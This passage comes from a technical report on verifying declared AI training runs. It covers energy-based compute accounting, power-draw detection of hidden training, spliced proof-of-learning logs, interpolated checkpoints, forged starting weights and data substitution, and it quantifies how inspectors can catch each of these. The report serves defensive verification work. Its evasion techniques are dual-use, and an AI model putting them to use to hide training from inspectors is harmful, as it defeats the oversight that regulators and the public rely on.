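where e_high and e_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, e_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and o is the uncertainty about the overhead, spread over the operations that the chip could do at peak. Hidden work must also fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free, which gives the capacity bound

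(1 − h) × g,

where g is the peak rate in the hidden work's number format divided by that in the declared format. The smaller of the two bounds applies. More declared work gives the developer more energy to hide behind but less time in which to use it, so the worst case lies in between.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip. They ran a matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory location. In a 16-bit format common in training, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. To measure the hidden work's energy use, they filled part of a ten-second window with declared work, added more and more multiplications of zeros, and fitted a line to the total energy. With 8-bit integers, which the A100 can process at twice the 16-bit peak rate, the hidden work used at least 0.51 picojoules per operation.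 An idle card drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. With an allowance for meter error, this range was 41.2 watts wide, which makes o about 0.132 picojoules.

The two bounds meet at h = 0.42, where the energy bound is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) / 0.51 = 1.16 and the capacity bound is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. In the worst case, even with a power meter and a confirmed number format, undetected hidden work could equal 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because 8-bit operations are faster. If the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, as Kimpson and colleagues expect of anyone secretly training a frontier model, the worst case is 0.66.

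These upper limits assume that the developer can combine the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work. To see how close a real schedule could come to them, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest and cheating runs that drew the same total energy. With declared work at 21.6% of peak, the cheating run did hidden work worth 41% of peak capacity, almost twice the declared work. The worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is far too large for the accounting in the example.

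The bound falls to 0.34 if the inspector re-runs the declared work and measures its energy, which removes most of the uncertainty about the declared operations. The inspector must also know the clock speed of the original run, because the voltage depends on it. Nobody can yet establish that speed from outside, and without it the bound stays near one. The bound drops to 0.071 if every hidden operation uses at least as much energy as those of a real language model. Kimpson and colleagues measured this with two configurations of one layer of such a model and found at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times the energy of multiplying zeros. If the inspector also rules out the low overhead of a cold card, because the chips were busy throughout, the bound falls to 0.059.

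That last value agrees with the 6% slack in the earlier example if the cluster runs close to its peak rate, but real training runs well below peak. At 40% utilization, the declared run uses 0.4 of peak capacity, so hidden work is 2.5 times as large as a fraction of the run as it is as a fraction of peak capacity. The last column below applies the bounds of Kimpson and colleagues to that case, using their measurements.

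| What the inspector knows or assumes | Worst case, as a share of peak capacity | At 40% utilization, as a share of the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw and declared number format | 1.16 | 280% |
| The same, with hidden work in a 16-bit format | 0.66 | 150% |
| Clock speed known and declared work re-run, hidden work in any format | 0.34 | 75% |
| Also: hidden operations cost as much as in the measured model layer | 0.071 | 15% |
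| Also: overhead of a busy card | 0.059 | 12% |

The second row is the whole unused 60% of the chips' peak rate, so the power reading adds nothing to what the inspector knew from the chips' specifications. A real cheater would get less than this, because much of the unused capacity is time spent waiting for data from memory or other chips, and hidden work could not fill all of it. Even so, the bottom row is above 10%. On these numbers, a developer who wants to hide a tenth of the example run doesn't need to fake any segments, and no number of replays will expose the hidden work.

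The overhead seems worth measuring better, because it accounts for most of the slack in the bottom row. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a trusted sensor for the overhead would cut the worst case to 0.030. At 40% utilization this is 4.7% of the declared run, so the developer would have to fake 533 segments. The audit can't work without the sensor, but with it the inspector could catch the developer by replaying 55 segments, which is half a percent of the training run.

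These calculations have the same limits as the measurements. Kimpson and colleagues tested one model of chip, could not control its clock, and used its built-in energy counter instead of an external meter. They give no bound for a whole facility, where a developer could also choose how to spread the declared work over the chips. The number format also matters for the minimum-faking formula, which treats each skipped operation as room for one hidden operation, but hidden work in a format that runs twice as fast needs only half as many faked segments. An inspector who suspects such work should measure U in chip time.

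### Detecting hidden training directly

An inspector can look for signs that the chips were training, rather than measure how much work they did. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how to do this from a facility's power draw. In large training runs, all chips compute at the same time and then exchange their results, so the power draw of the whole facility rises and falls about once a second. The rate drifts, so Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves to follow it. In simulations of a data center whose operator claimed it was only answering users' requests, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A meter that takes two readings a second is sufficient.

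They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, but only large variations in the amount of work per step were effective. The strongest version hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In tests with a 30-million-weight model, this version took 93% more computing to reach the same loss, and the other effective version took 267% more. If the lower figure held for large models, a developer would have to hide 1,930 segments' worth of computing to get the benefit of 1,000.

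The simulated facility's declared work was mostly inference, the use of finished models. A cluster with a large declared training run shows the rhythm even without a hidden run, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify which run it comes from. A developer could also install batteries to smooth the power draw before it reaches the meter, though the inspector could respond by metering the batteries.

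A sensor on each chip gives a more detailed signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A statistical model was fitted to the declared work, here inference and idling, and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between inference and hidden training, the model detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

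The recordings of declared work are the weak point. If the developer trains while the inspector is making them, the monitor accepts training as normal and gives no warning. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed every window of one disguised run. A missing recording can be just as bad. When one part of the reference included idling and another left it out, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

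Neither method measures how many operations the hidden training used, and nobody has yet tested either on a chip whose declared work is training. They are useful for chips that the developer declares idle or assigns to inference, which are the obvious place to put hidden work. An inspector who can rule out training on those chips has less capacity left to account for.

### Extending the declared model or training a second one

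A developer can use hidden operations to train the declared model more than the log shows, or to train another model that isn't in the log. Both are counted the same way in the accounting, but they differ in what the developer gains and in what faking can achieve.

Faked segments can't give the declared model more training than the cluster can perform. If the run fills the cluster, leaving no slack, a developer who skips 1,000 segments and uses the freed chips on the same model ends up with exactly the declared amount of training, on different data. To exceed the declared total, the developer needs slack or must take the operations from another workload and falsify that workload. The developer must also join the extra training to the declared model somewhere in the log, which may take very few faked segments.

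The gain from more of the same pretraining is modest. Scaling laws usually express a model's loss as a fixed floor plus terms that shrink as a power of the number of weights and the number of training tokens. Published fits disagree about the exponents, so this estimate uses a round figure of 0.3 for tokens. Training on 10% more tokens then shrinks the token term by 2.8%, while doubling the tokens shrinks it by 19%. The 10% extension therefore gives about 15% of the benefit of a doubling, nearly the same as under the logarithmic law that Shavit assumed. With only 6% slack, the token term shrinks by 1.7%. Baker and colleagues caution that such laws are imprecise and may hold only in a limited range, but even if the exponent were off by a factor of two, a 10% extension would not attract a developer who fears exposure.

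Using the hidden compute to train a second model is a more serious possibility. Skipping 1,000 segments removes a tenth of the declared model's data and raises its data term by 3.2%, which nobody outside the company is likely to notice. This frees 9.6 × 10^23 operations for the second model, about three times what GPT-3 took. If the pace of improvement that Patel and Han measured also holds at this scale, the second model could match one trained with the whole 10^25 operations three and a half years earlier. Tests of the declared model will not reveal the second one, which leaves no trace in the declared model's weights, so the inspector has to rely on the gaps in the log and in the accounting.

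The inspector can set U to the compute needed to train the smallest secret model that would matter. If that model takes as much compute as GPT-3, U is 3.3% of the example run. With no slack, the developer must fake 328 segments, and 90 replays give a 95% chance of catching the developer. With 6% slack, the developer doesn't need to fake any segments.

A developer can also train a hidden second model across several declared runs, saving it when one run ends and resuming during the next. Slack of 6% adds up to 22 days of the whole cluster's capacity in a year. Two runs the size of the example provide 12% of a run, enough to hide the 10% model without a false entry in either log. An inspector who assesses each run separately will never see more than 6% unexplained. The figure to compare with U is therefore the total unexplained capacity over the whole period in which the developer could have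 been training the hidden model, which may be years.

### Chips outside the accounting

The formula covers only chips that the inspector knows about. A developer with undeclared chips can train a second model on them and truthfully report everything it does on the declared ones, so the minimum it must fabricate is zero, regardless of the slack.

A cheater would not need many undeclared chips. A thousand chips of the kind in the example, at 40% utilization, complete a tenth of the example run in 28 days. Baker and colleagues designed their verification measures for the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is more than this cluster would involve. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers, because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. They would rather track chips from the factory onward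 than search for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and a data center can be hard to tell from other industrial buildings on a satellite image.

The extra chips needn't be secret either, because a developer can rent them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that a customer can spread its work over several cloud providers so that none of them sees the total. It proposes that providers share their records of how much computing each customer used. Unless someone adds up those records, a developer can stay under every provider's limit and pass even a perfect replay audit.

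## Joining a secretly trained model to the declared log

A developer who has trained a model on rented or undeclared chips may want to deploy it as the declared model. To do so, it needs a log that ends in the secret model's weights. It could record the first part of one run, then the last part of the hidden run, and present the two as a single run. The point where they meet is called a splice. Only the segment containing the splice is faked, however long the hidden run was. The other segments replay correctly because the developer really did that training.

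The splice is a single faked segment, so an inspector relying only on random replay would have to replay 9,500 of the example run's 10,000 segments for a 95% chance of finding it. Jia and colleagues foresaw this problem when they designed proof-of-learning. They joined the logs of unrelated runs for image classifiers that took 390 steps per pass through the data. They calculated that an inspector who replays one random step per pass has a 1 in 390 chance of finding the splice.

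### The hidden run still needs chips

What the developer gains depends on where it puts the splice. Suppose the hidden run took as much computing as H segments, and the developer joins it to the log after segment j. The final model has the hidden training plus the N − j − 1 segments after the splice, but nothing from the first j segments, which went into a different model. Its training exceeds the declared amount by

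H − j − 1

segments' worth. If the splice comes halfway through the example run, a hidden run worth 5,000 segments brings no extra training, only different data. If it comes in the very first segment, nearly all the hidden training is extra.

A splice conceals where the weights came from, but it doesn't free any chips. An inspector who uses compute accounting on every chip the developer could have used forces the developer to cover the hidden run as well, with slack or with skipped work. In the notation of the accounting formula, the minimum faking becomes

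k ≥ 1 + N(U − sC) / ((1 − c)D)

whenever the hidden work U exceeds the slack sC. For the earlier case of a hidden run a tenth the size of the declared one, the splice adds one faked segment to the 1,000 needed without slack or the 400 needed with 6% slack. With 10% slack the splice is the only one. The measurements of Kimpson and colleagues left at least 12% of the declared run unexplained unless the inspector had a better sensor for the chips' overhead, so one is the realistic figure for now. A hidden run that finished before the accounting began needs no cover at all.

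### Tests that cover every segment

A spliced segment looks very unusual, but replaying segments at random does not take advantage of this. Choi and colleagues propose checking every segment with tests that take little compute, then replaying the segments that stand out and a few chosen at random.

The simplest test measures how far the weights moved during a segment, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Separately trained models are far apart by this measure. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random starting weights and data order. The finished models were 71.5 apart on average, and each set of weights had a length of 55.5. The angle between two such models is therefore about 80 degrees, which makes their weights nearly unrelated. In the experiments of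 Jia and colleagues, the jump at the splice was about as large as the distance between unrelated models and far larger than any honest step in the log. An inspector who replayed only the largest step of each pass would have found it.

For the example run, this test takes about 3 × 10^15 operations, or three seconds on one chip at peak performance. Reading 4 petabytes of logged weights would take much longer.

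The inspector can also compute each checkpoint's average loss on held-out texts and look for sudden changes. A splice from an early point in the log to a fully trained model would lower the loss abruptly. To avoid this, the developer has to join the runs where their losses are about equal. In ordinary pretraining, the hidden run is then usually about as long as the part of the log it replaces, so the developer can use different data but gains little extra training. The loss curve is less useful for detecting hidden training that improves the model at something the held-out texts don't measure, as reinforcement learning may do.

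The memorization test uses the temporary extra fit to recent data that also reveals skipped texts. Choi and colleagues define the memorization score of a text d at a checkpoint with weights W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts at W) − (loss on d at W).

If the loss averages 3.00 on held-out texts and is 2.95 on a text from the log, that text's score is 0.05. Comparing with held-out texts removes the effect of the model's general improvement during training. In an honest run, the average score for a segment's texts stays near zero until the model trains on them and is highest at the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

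Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a simulated splice in GPT-2. The log had 18 segments and switched to a second GPT-2 run after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between consecutive checkpoints jumped sharply in the spliced segment. The splice was also visible in the memorization scores. Normally a checkpoint fits the texts of earlier segments slightly better than unseen ones, but the checkpoints after the splice showed no such effect for texts logged before it.

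Checking the earlier segments matters because a developer can truthfully log the last texts that the hidden run used, so the checkpoint after the splice fits its own segment's texts as it should. If the hidden run had also used the earlier segments' texts, the checkpoint would show some trace of them too, but the jump in the weights would remain. The experiment did not include this case.

### What the tests cost, and how far to trust them

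The 1.3% of training compute that Choi and colleagues give for their tests comes from a short calculation. The inspector samples 1% of a segment's texts and computes their loss at the start and end checkpoints. It also computes the loss at the end checkpoint for equally many held-out texts and equally many texts from elsewhere in the run. That makes four loss computations for each sampled text, each taking about a third as much computing as training on a text:

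4 × 1/3 × 1% ≈ 1.3%.

In the example run this is 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or just under four days on 1,000 chips. The same compute would cover 133 random replays, which would have only a 1.3% chance of including the spliced segment. The figure excludes the check that exposed the splice in GPT-2, a comparison with earlier segments, but the inspector needs that check only around segments where the weights have moved suspiciously far.

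The memorization test is less certain to work on a frontier model. The largest model Choi and colleagues tested has a billion weights and belongs to Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models, and was sometimes visible with a sample of only 0.1%. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. By the last checkpoints it had almost vanished in the 70-million-weight model, but it was still clear in the billion-weight model.

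Later work supports the trend with model size. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested whether Pythia models retain traces of the order of their training data after further training, and found much stronger evidence of this in a model with 6.9 billion weights than in those with 1.4 billion or fewer. A tiny model trained for ten passes over the same stories kept strong traces of the data order for at least three passes.

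*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, found that training order has little effect on which texts a model can recite word for word. This is weak evidence against the memorization test, which needs only a small difference in loss, because exact recitation is a much coarser measure. Batch size is a stronger reason for caution. A step of the example run uses 33 times as many tokens as a step of the GPT-2 run, so each text has a smaller share in the update, and nobody has shown that the effect persists with batches this large.

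A good score also doesn't rule out training on undeclared data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which instead has the trainer record a fingerprint of the weights at every step, points out that a model can fit all its logged data in the right order and still have learned from other data. The memorization test can expose a splice when the model lacks something it should remember, but it can't reveal what else the model learned.

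### Smoothing the jump takes more faked segments

A developer who expects the distance test can spread the jump over several segments by logging invented checkpoints between the two runs. In the published version of this attack, called interpolation, each invented checkpoint is a weighted average of the weights on either side of the jump. No single segment then moves the weights very far, but all of these segments are faked, because none of them came from training.

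The movements in the invented segments must add up to at least the length of the jump, since no route is shorter than a straight line. Let J be that length and m the distance that a typical honest segment moves the weights. If the inspector replays every segment that moves them more than t times m, the developer has to fake at least

J / (t × m)

segments to stay below the limit. A rough value for J follows if successive segments move the weights in unrelated directions. The distance from the start then grows with the square root of the number of segments, and a run of 10,000 segments ends about 100m from where it began. The table uses this value for a splice from the start of the log to a hidden model of that length.

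| Movement that triggers a replay | Minimum faking | Random replays for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 segment | 9,500 |
| 10 times the typical distance | 10 | about 2,590 |
| 5 times | 20 | about 1,390 |
| 2 times | 50 | about 580 |
| 1.5 times | 67 | about 440 |

Even a loose limit therefore saves the inspector most of the replays. J is only an estimate. The developer needs fewer fakes if successive movements partly cancel out, which shortens the jump, and more if they mostly point the same way. An inspector can measure the ratio J/m on earlier runs that it trusts. It should take the typical distance from neighboring segments, because the movements change with the learning rate during a run.

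The memorization test makes interpolation even harder. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and filled the rest of the log with blends leading to a final checkpoint. The held-out loss looked normal, because a forger can place the blends to produce a normal curve. But the invented checkpoints did not fit the texts logged for their segments in the usual way, and a 1% sample was enough to show this. They got the same result with the billion-weight Pythia model, blending from the 67th checkpoint to the 80th.

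Random replay would also work well against such a log. Blending everything after the fifth checkpoint fakes 13 of the 18 segments, so replaying three segments at random has a 99% chance of including at least one fake. If the same log had only a single splice, the inspector would need to replay all 18 segments to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could restore the memorization pattern by training each invented checkpoint on the texts logged for it. They expect the distance test to detect the extra movement, but they did not check this. The invented segments would still fail replay, and the extra training would use chip time.

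### A trained model declared as a random start

A developer can avoid even the one faked segment by claiming that the hidden model's weights are the random weights training started from. Every segment then replays correctly. Jia and colleagues considered a thief who does this with a stolen model, claiming that its weights were a lucky initialization.

Their remedy was a statistical test that compares each layer's starting weights with the random distribution the developer claims to have drawn them from. In honest runs, at least one layer failed this test after an average of seven training steps for one image classifier and a single step for another, when both models were still barely better than guessing. The test therefore easily detects ordinary trained weights, but Choi and colleagues consider it too loose because later attackers found starting weights that pass it and still give the forger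 an advantage.

They propose to take the choice away from the developer. The developer hashes every text in the data set, joins the hashes end to end, adds a number r and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the texts, and ∘ means joining end to end. The developer may choose the 32-bit number r, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Public random generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The texts at the end of that order become the held-out set, so the developer can't pick those either. An inspector needs only the hashes of the texts to recompute the seed and check everything that follows from it.

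Changing a single bit of one text completely changes both the starting weights and the order of the texts. The developer therefore can't pass off a trained model as the starting point and must again fake at least one segment, which can be checked with the distance and memorization tests. Fixing the order also prevents a developer from crafting texts to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must choose all the texts before it knows which weights each one will update. Choi and colleagues note that this defense would fail against texts that have the desired effect on almost any weights, but they know of no way to make such texts. Baker and colleagues repeated the caveat two years later.

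The inspector still has to confirm that the developer used the required order. For each segment, it counts the sampled texts whose memorization scores improved by more than the median for texts from the whole run. If the logged order were false, about half of the sampled texts would exceed that median, and the chance of 65 or more out of 100 doing so would be about 0.2%. The inspector can also combine the evidence from many segments.

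Choi and colleagues argue informally that a developer has no realistic hope of reaching the hidden model's weights by training honestly on false data with one random seed after another. The units in a hidden layer can change places without affecting what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. Neither the random start nor the training favors any of these arrangements, so a run is equally likely to end at any of them. A layer of only 20 units has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, arrangements. If they all lie far apart, a training run has less than one chance in 10^18 of ending near the one in the hidden model, and each new attempt takes another full run. The argument fails for some very simple networks, and Choi and colleagues did not prove that the arrangements of a large trained model lie far apart.

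A developer must know its data in advance to compute the seed. If the data arrive in large portions, the developer can compute a new seed for each, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data beforehand. An inspector could still require reinforcement learning to start from the last sealed pretraining checkpoint, which would fix the starting weights but not the data.

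Models that openly build on earlier ones need a similar rule. Jia and colleagues would require a log for every earlier model in the lineage, and they call the linked logs a chain of trust. A developer can hide a splice in any of these logs, so the inspector has to audit each one. False alarms also accumulate. If an honest log passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten honest logs passes only about 90% of the time.

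### How researchers broke proof-of-learning

Choi and colleagues say their tests catch all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature. Rui Zhang and others described the first of these in 2021, the year Jia and colleagues published the scheme. Their attacks make a false log with less computing than honest training takes. Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce them. One never worked, and another succeeded with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10% but failed when both were ten times smaller. The inspector sets both values, so it can prevent that attack.

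Fang and colleagues then found two weaknesses that did not depend on such settings. The more serious was the fixed tolerance. If both the logged and the replayed movement are much smaller than the tolerance, the segment passes whatever it contains. They built logs in which every movement was this small, which took almost no computing to make and passed even when the verifier replayed every update. The detection formula is useless against such logs because the faked segments pass when checked.

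The solution is to measure the error relative to how far the weights move. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the logged and replayed weights at the end of a segment by the average distance that the two moved. If an honest segment moves the weights by 10 and the replay misses by 0.1, the relative error is 1%. If a faked segment moves them by 0.001 and the replay hardly moves them, the gap is about 0.001. Any practical fixed tolerance would accept that gap, but the relative error is about 200%. Fang and colleagues tested a similar rule, which rejects a segment unless the gap is smaller than both movements, and it stopped every attack known at the time. The minimum of 50 or 67 faked segments in the table holds only if the inspector uses a relative tolerance.

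The other weakness was that verifiers replayed only the largest updates. Fang and colleagues put five large but genuine updates into each pass through the data and invented the rest, so a verifier who checked the five largest found nothing wrong. Jia and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested adding some random checks, which Choi and colleagues include. Almost any random check would expose such a log, because nearly all of it is false.

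Schemes that avoid replay have problems too. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defeated a scheme that looked only at statistical properties of the checkpoints. None of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried could distinguish a fabricated run from an honest one if the forger had copied genuine statistics, but replay caught such runs. *PoLO* (2025) avoids the attacks on replay by checking that each stage of training carries a hidden mark derived from the stage before. This may help settle who owns a model, but it doesn't test whether the declared data produced the weights.

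The 2023 tests thus counter the published attacks, though the evidence differs by attack. Choi and colleagues tested splices and interpolation in experiments, but for forged starting weights and crafted data they relied on the argument about seeds. No one can yet prove that a replay scheme is secure. Fang and colleagues trace this to open problems in the theory of deep learning, such as how the small errors from different hardware behave during training. A developer may therefore find a forgery that takes less work than any in the literature, so the figures for minimum faking apply only to known methods.

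A developer can also declare a training program that itself steers the weights toward the hidden model. Chang and colleagues describe programs that add a pull toward a chosen model to the normal training objective, and Baker and colleagues mention a cruder one that overwrites the weights with values stored in the supposed training data. The inspector runs the same program during replay and gets the same result, so no segment counts as faked. Chang and colleagues propose to detect such programs by reconstructing training data from the log and testing how well new models learn from them. But their method picks the best of several rival claims to a model, and an inspector with a single log has no rival claim to compare. A more direct remedy is to read the program before accepting the log.

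## Substituting a different data mix

A developer who only wants the declared model to know or do something else can keep the declared run and train on texts other than those in the log, rather than splice in weights from a different run. This combines data subtraction and data addition in the same segment. It takes as many operations as the declared training, so compute accounting can't reveal it. The number of segments the developer must fake depends on how many tokens it needs to replace, and even more on how it arranges them.

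### One percent of the data, packed or spread

Suppose the developer wants to replace 1% of the example run's data, or 160 billion tokens. If it spreads the replacements evenly, every step contains 160,000 undeclared tokens, or 20 of the step's 2,000 texts. All 10,000 segments are then faked, and a single exact replay exposes the developer. If it packs the same tokens together, they fill only 100 segments, and the inspector needs 294 replays for a 95% chance of catching one.

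Other arrangements fall in between. If the developer replaces a share q of the run's data, and a share φ of the data in each segment it touches, it must fake

k = qN/φ

segments. The table shows the result for q = 1%.

| Share of a faked segment's data that is false | Faked segments | Replays for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 14 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 50% | 200 | 148 |
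| 100% | 100 | 294 |

The number of tokens matters much less than how they are distributed. Doubling the packed amount to 2% of the run halves the number of replays to 148, but spreading the original 1% evenly reduces it to one.

The top row requires a replay precise enough to detect a change in 1% of a segment's texts. If the tolerance is too loose, all 10,000 faked segments pass, and spreading the false data is safer for the developer. Liu and Sharma tested substitution, addition and subtraction attacks while replaying 1% of a run's updates, and detected almost every attack large enough to poison a model by published estimates. But they distributed the false data uniformly, which makes it easiest to catch. Their guarantee depends on the number of invalid updates, so it weakens when a developer packs the same false tokens into fewer updates.

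### Adding undeclared data to one segment

Choi and colleagues tested adding data on its own. They added either 50% more web text of the same kind or 5% more data from GitHub code to the first, tenth or last of the 18 segments in their GPT-2 run, and repeated each case with four random seeds.

The memorization test, with a 1% sample, found no difference between the honest and false segments because the model had trained on every logged text. The distance test did better because the weights moved noticeably farther in the altered segments. When Choi and colleagues replayed those segments, the logged end checkpoints were farther from the replayed ones than honest repetitions were from one another. Replay also detected added data equal to only 1/32 of a single segment of the 70-million-weight Pythia model's training. In the example run, 1/32 of a segment is 50 million tokens.

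The distance test works when a few segments stand out from their neighbors. If the developer adds data to every segment, all the distances rise together and none stands out, so Choi and colleagues also replay some random segments to establish the normal distance. They concede that their defenses would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments. A developer could add 800 million tokens to the example run by adding 5% extra data to each of ten segments. An inspector relying on random replay would need about 2,590 replays to have a 95% chance of finding one of the ten.

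Substitution removes the signal that the distance test relies on. Adam scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the distance the weights move depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. A developer who drops one declared batch for each undeclared batch it adds leaves the number of steps unchanged, which keeps the distance normal.

The dropped texts still raise λ, the memorization test's estimate of the skipped share, to at least the share that the developer replaced. If the inspector replays every segment where λ exceeds 0.05, the developer can safely replace no more than 5% of any segment. Replacing 160 billion tokens then requires the developer to fake 2,000 segments instead of 100, so 14 random replays are enough. The memorization test takes as much compute as 133 replays, for a total equivalent to 147 replays, half of the 294 that random replay alone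 would need.

The saving in replays is larger for smaller cheats. Packing 16 billion tokens takes ten segments, which random replay can catch only by repeating a quarter of the run. With the 5% limit, packing the same tokens takes 200 segments, and the inspector needs the equivalent of 281 replays in all. This assumes that λ stays well below 0.05 in honest segments of a frontier model, which nobody has shown. Each false alarm requires another replay. Choi and colleagues warn that a developer might combine attacks so that each hides the other's trace, for example by using a lower learning rate than it reported to shrink a suspicious movement. Such a segment would still fail replay, but the inspector would have no reason to choose it.

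### How much a changed mix changes the model

Whether 1% of the data is enough to be worth the risk is a question about training, and researchers have tried to answer it with data-mixing laws. These extend ordinary scaling laws by adding the share of each kind of text, or domain. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, propose the form

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₘhₘ^γₘ) + A/P^α + B/T^β.

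Here L is the loss on some target text, P the number of weights, T the number of training tokens and h₁ to hₘ the shares of the m domains. The other letters are constants, which Shukor and colleagues fitted on models of up to 1.4 billion weights trained on seven domains. They then predicted the losses of models with three and seven billion weights. The average error was 0.3% on one collection of web text and 1.2% on GitHub code.

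In this version, only the second term depends on the mix. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a 2026 survey, says that changing the mix shifts the floor of the loss but not the rate of improvement. A developer who secretly improves the mix would therefore lower the floor, which longer training on the declared mix could not do.

The term also has diminishing returns. Suppose only one domain matters for the target and its exponent γ is 0.5. Raising that domain from 1% to 2% of the data shrinks the term by 29%. Raising it from 20% to 21% takes the same 160 billion tokens but shrinks the term by only 2.4%. A small substitution therefore helps most when it adds a kind of data that the declared mix almost lacks, as is usually true of data the rules forbid.

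An inspector shouldn't use this formula to set a detection target, though. In the runs used to fit it, Shukor and colleagues gave every domain at least 10% of the data, so a share of 1% is outside the range they tested. They also kept the mix constant throughout each run, so the formula doesn't account for when in the run the model trains on each domain.

A data source's effect can change abruptly when its share of the mix is low. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and counted how many facts a model could recall. A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, recall stayed near zero even after they extended training 16-fold and each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.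 They argue that a model with limited capacity learns what lowers the overall loss most, which excludes rare facts. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, also attribute part of the effect of a mix to competition for capacity.

Larger models have more spare capacity, so they can learn rarer facts. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, the frequency at which a fact had to appear to be learned was inversely proportional to the number of weights raised to the power of 1.15. A model ten times as large could learn facts that appeared a fourteenth as often. If a one-billion-weight model needed some kind of knowledge to make up 1% of its data, the 100-billion-weight model of the example run would need only about 0.005%, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is half a segment, though the estimate relies on a long extrapolation.

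The form of the data also matters. Gu and colleagues trained a model on a mix in which Wikipedia biographies made up a tenth of the data. When they added very short restatements of the same facts, while keeping the overall share at a tenth, the model learned 20 times as many facts. So an inspector who counts tokens may be wrong by a factor of ten or more about the minimum amount of data a cheater must substitute to gain anything.

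Researchers disagree about how far small experiments can be trusted here. Shukor and colleagues and Dai and Zheng both predict good mixes for large models from small ones. But *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) observes that data-mixture experiments often don't carry over to larger scales, and Gu and colleagues warn that a small model may give almost no indication of what a larger one will learn from a small domain. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Average loss on a broad domain changes smoothly, while recall of a particular set of facts may not. Recall is the dangerous case for an inspector, because small experiments to find out how much forbidden data a model needs may show no effect at an amount that is enough for the declared model. The inspector could then set the detection target too high.

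### What developers gain from a short late phase

Developers provide better evidence on packed data. Many end pretraining with a phase they call mid-training, which usually takes a small part of the run and uses selected texts such as mathematics, code and worked solutions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account. It describes a family of fully open language models and compares them with other open models before and after such phases.

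The table converts four of these phases into segments of the example run in two ways. The first figure assumes the example model would need the same number of tokens, and the second assumes it would need the same share of its training.

| Model | Tokens in the late phase | Share of training so far | Math score before and after | Segments of the example run | Replays for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
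| OLMo 2 7B | 50 billion | 1.2% | 12.7, about 41 | 32 or 124 | 890 or 240 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100 billion | 1.7% | 23.5, 59.8 | 63 or 167 | 460 or 180 |
| Olmo 3 32B (one run) | 100 billion | 1.8% | 48.4, 66.8 | 63 or 179 | 460 or 165 |
| Marin 8B | 1.3 trillion | 10.5% | 11.2, 40.5 | 813 or 1,049 | 36 or 27 |

Nobody knows which conversion is closer for a model of 100 billion weights, so a cautious inspector would use the smaller number of segments.

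Some of these gains come from the learning rate rather than the selected data. Developers usually lower it during the late phase, which improves a model on almost any text. Ettinger and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the same model different late phases of 100 billion tokens each. After a mix without mathematics, code or worked reasoning, the model scored 27.5 in math and 11.9 in code. After the final mix, which included them, it scored 57.3 and 31.2. Its general knowledge scores were nearly the same after both. A developer who logged the first mix and trained on the second would gain about 30 points in math by faking 63 segments.

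When Ettinger and colleagues tried a more extreme mix, replacing the question-answering and instruction data with more math, code and reasoning, the math score rose to 60.8, but the score on non-scientific multiple-choice questions fell from 77.4 to 69.6. An inspector who knows what the declared mix should produce might notice such a drop. The inspector would not see one with the balanced mix, although its math score would look surprisingly high to anyone who tested it.

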